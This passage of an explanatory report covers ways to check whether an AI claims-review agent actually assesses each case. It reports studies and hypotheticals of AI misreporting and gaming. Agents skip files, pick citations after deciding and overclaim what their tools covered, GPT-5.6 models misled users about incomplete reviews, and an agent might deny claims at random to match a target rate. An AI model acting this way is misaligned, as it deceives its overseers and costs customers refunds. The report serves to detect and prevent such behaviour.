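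For agents that work through files, delegating to subagents has the best measured results. When Smyth and colleagues required it, the average share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%. Claude Opus 5 reported 95.7% of the planted defects, up from 69.7%, while Claude Sonnet 5 reported only 53.7%, up from 27.7%.

Simpler changes can also help. Shin found that a single correction got models to read files individually in all 30 sessions where they had first ignored the instruction to do so. Asking for a report after each file worked at least half the time for five of six models, but never for Llama 3.3 70B. These are old models, and reading files one by one doesn't guarantee individual judgment.

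**Requiring each decision to cite a fact from its case** lets a program check that the fact appears in the claim. Agents will probably comply, since the models in Shin's study recorded a rationale for each decision in 97% of the sessions where they were asked for one. But an agent can choose the citation after making the decision.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested this in models that answer questions from supplied documents. The researchers pasted four words into passages, and 10.7% of the cited sentences they tested then pointed to a passage whose only connection to the claim was those words. The rate ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across four datasets. Experiments on a model's internal workings in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) suggest that this happens because a separate shortcut can produce the citation while the model generates the answer.

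The shop can test citations by changing or removing the cited fact and running the claim again. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) used a similar method on 200 questions. It asked models which document's removal would change their decision most, then removed each document in turn to check. It concluded that the models' answers were unreliable.

**The agent should be able to say which cases it didn't assess.** Offering that option may not be enough, though. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models the labels "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" and told them not to reduce conflicting evidence to one side. They still picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of 150 claims labelled as conflicting. When asked about the evidence in a fresh session, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side.

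Training agents to admit failure hasn't solved the problem either. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reported reducing its o3 model's false claims by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Clearer tool output looks more promising. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), agents overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of claim, when the descriptions of their tools' results were misleading. With plain descriptions, overclaiming fell to 8% for the scope of a search, 0% for its completeness and 20% for uncertain estimates. It stayed at 94% for the origin of identifiers, because agents kept presenting a document's ID as the ID of a scan. The shop's file reader could display "24 of 200 claims opened" after each read, and a program could mark the unopened claims "not reviewed" without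 relying on the agent.

**Retesting with new planted cases.** Suppose the shop plants ten new bad claims and requires the agent to deny at least six. An agent that catches 85% of bad claims, as the model did on single claims, would fail about 1% of the time. One that catches 7.5%, like the original agent, would pass less than once in 30,000 attempts. An agent that neglects a quarter of the batch could still pass, so the investigator should check coverage again.

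The new report can't replace the log. The majority vote of nine people who read only the text of Shin's sessions identified none of the 15 in which the model had followed the instructions. The shop should also keep a fixed set of decided claims to rerun whenever the model changes. Sunkavalli found that rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of five shifts in models' marking.

### Repairs that change only the appearance

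Asking for more varied decisions can hide a blanket rule. Suppose the shop tells the agent that about 40 claims should fail, and the agent denies 37 of its earlier approvals at random to reach that number. The split between approvals and denials now matches the reviewers' exactly, but only about 7 of the new denials are right, and about 30 customers with good claims lose their refunds.

Examples of marked work can create the same false reassurance. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had models mark 55 scripts of five physics essays each. Giving the models examples of marked work brought their average mark close to the human average, but their ranking of the scripts still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The researchers caution that unreliable human marks limit what such comparisons can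 show.

Telling an agent to be stricter may only replace one default with another. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5-mini's ratings of research papers were highly sensitive to instructions about its stance as a reviewer. If the shop tries a stricter prompt, it should repeat the decisive and irrelevant edits, because a rise in denials doesn't show that the agent is denying the right claims.
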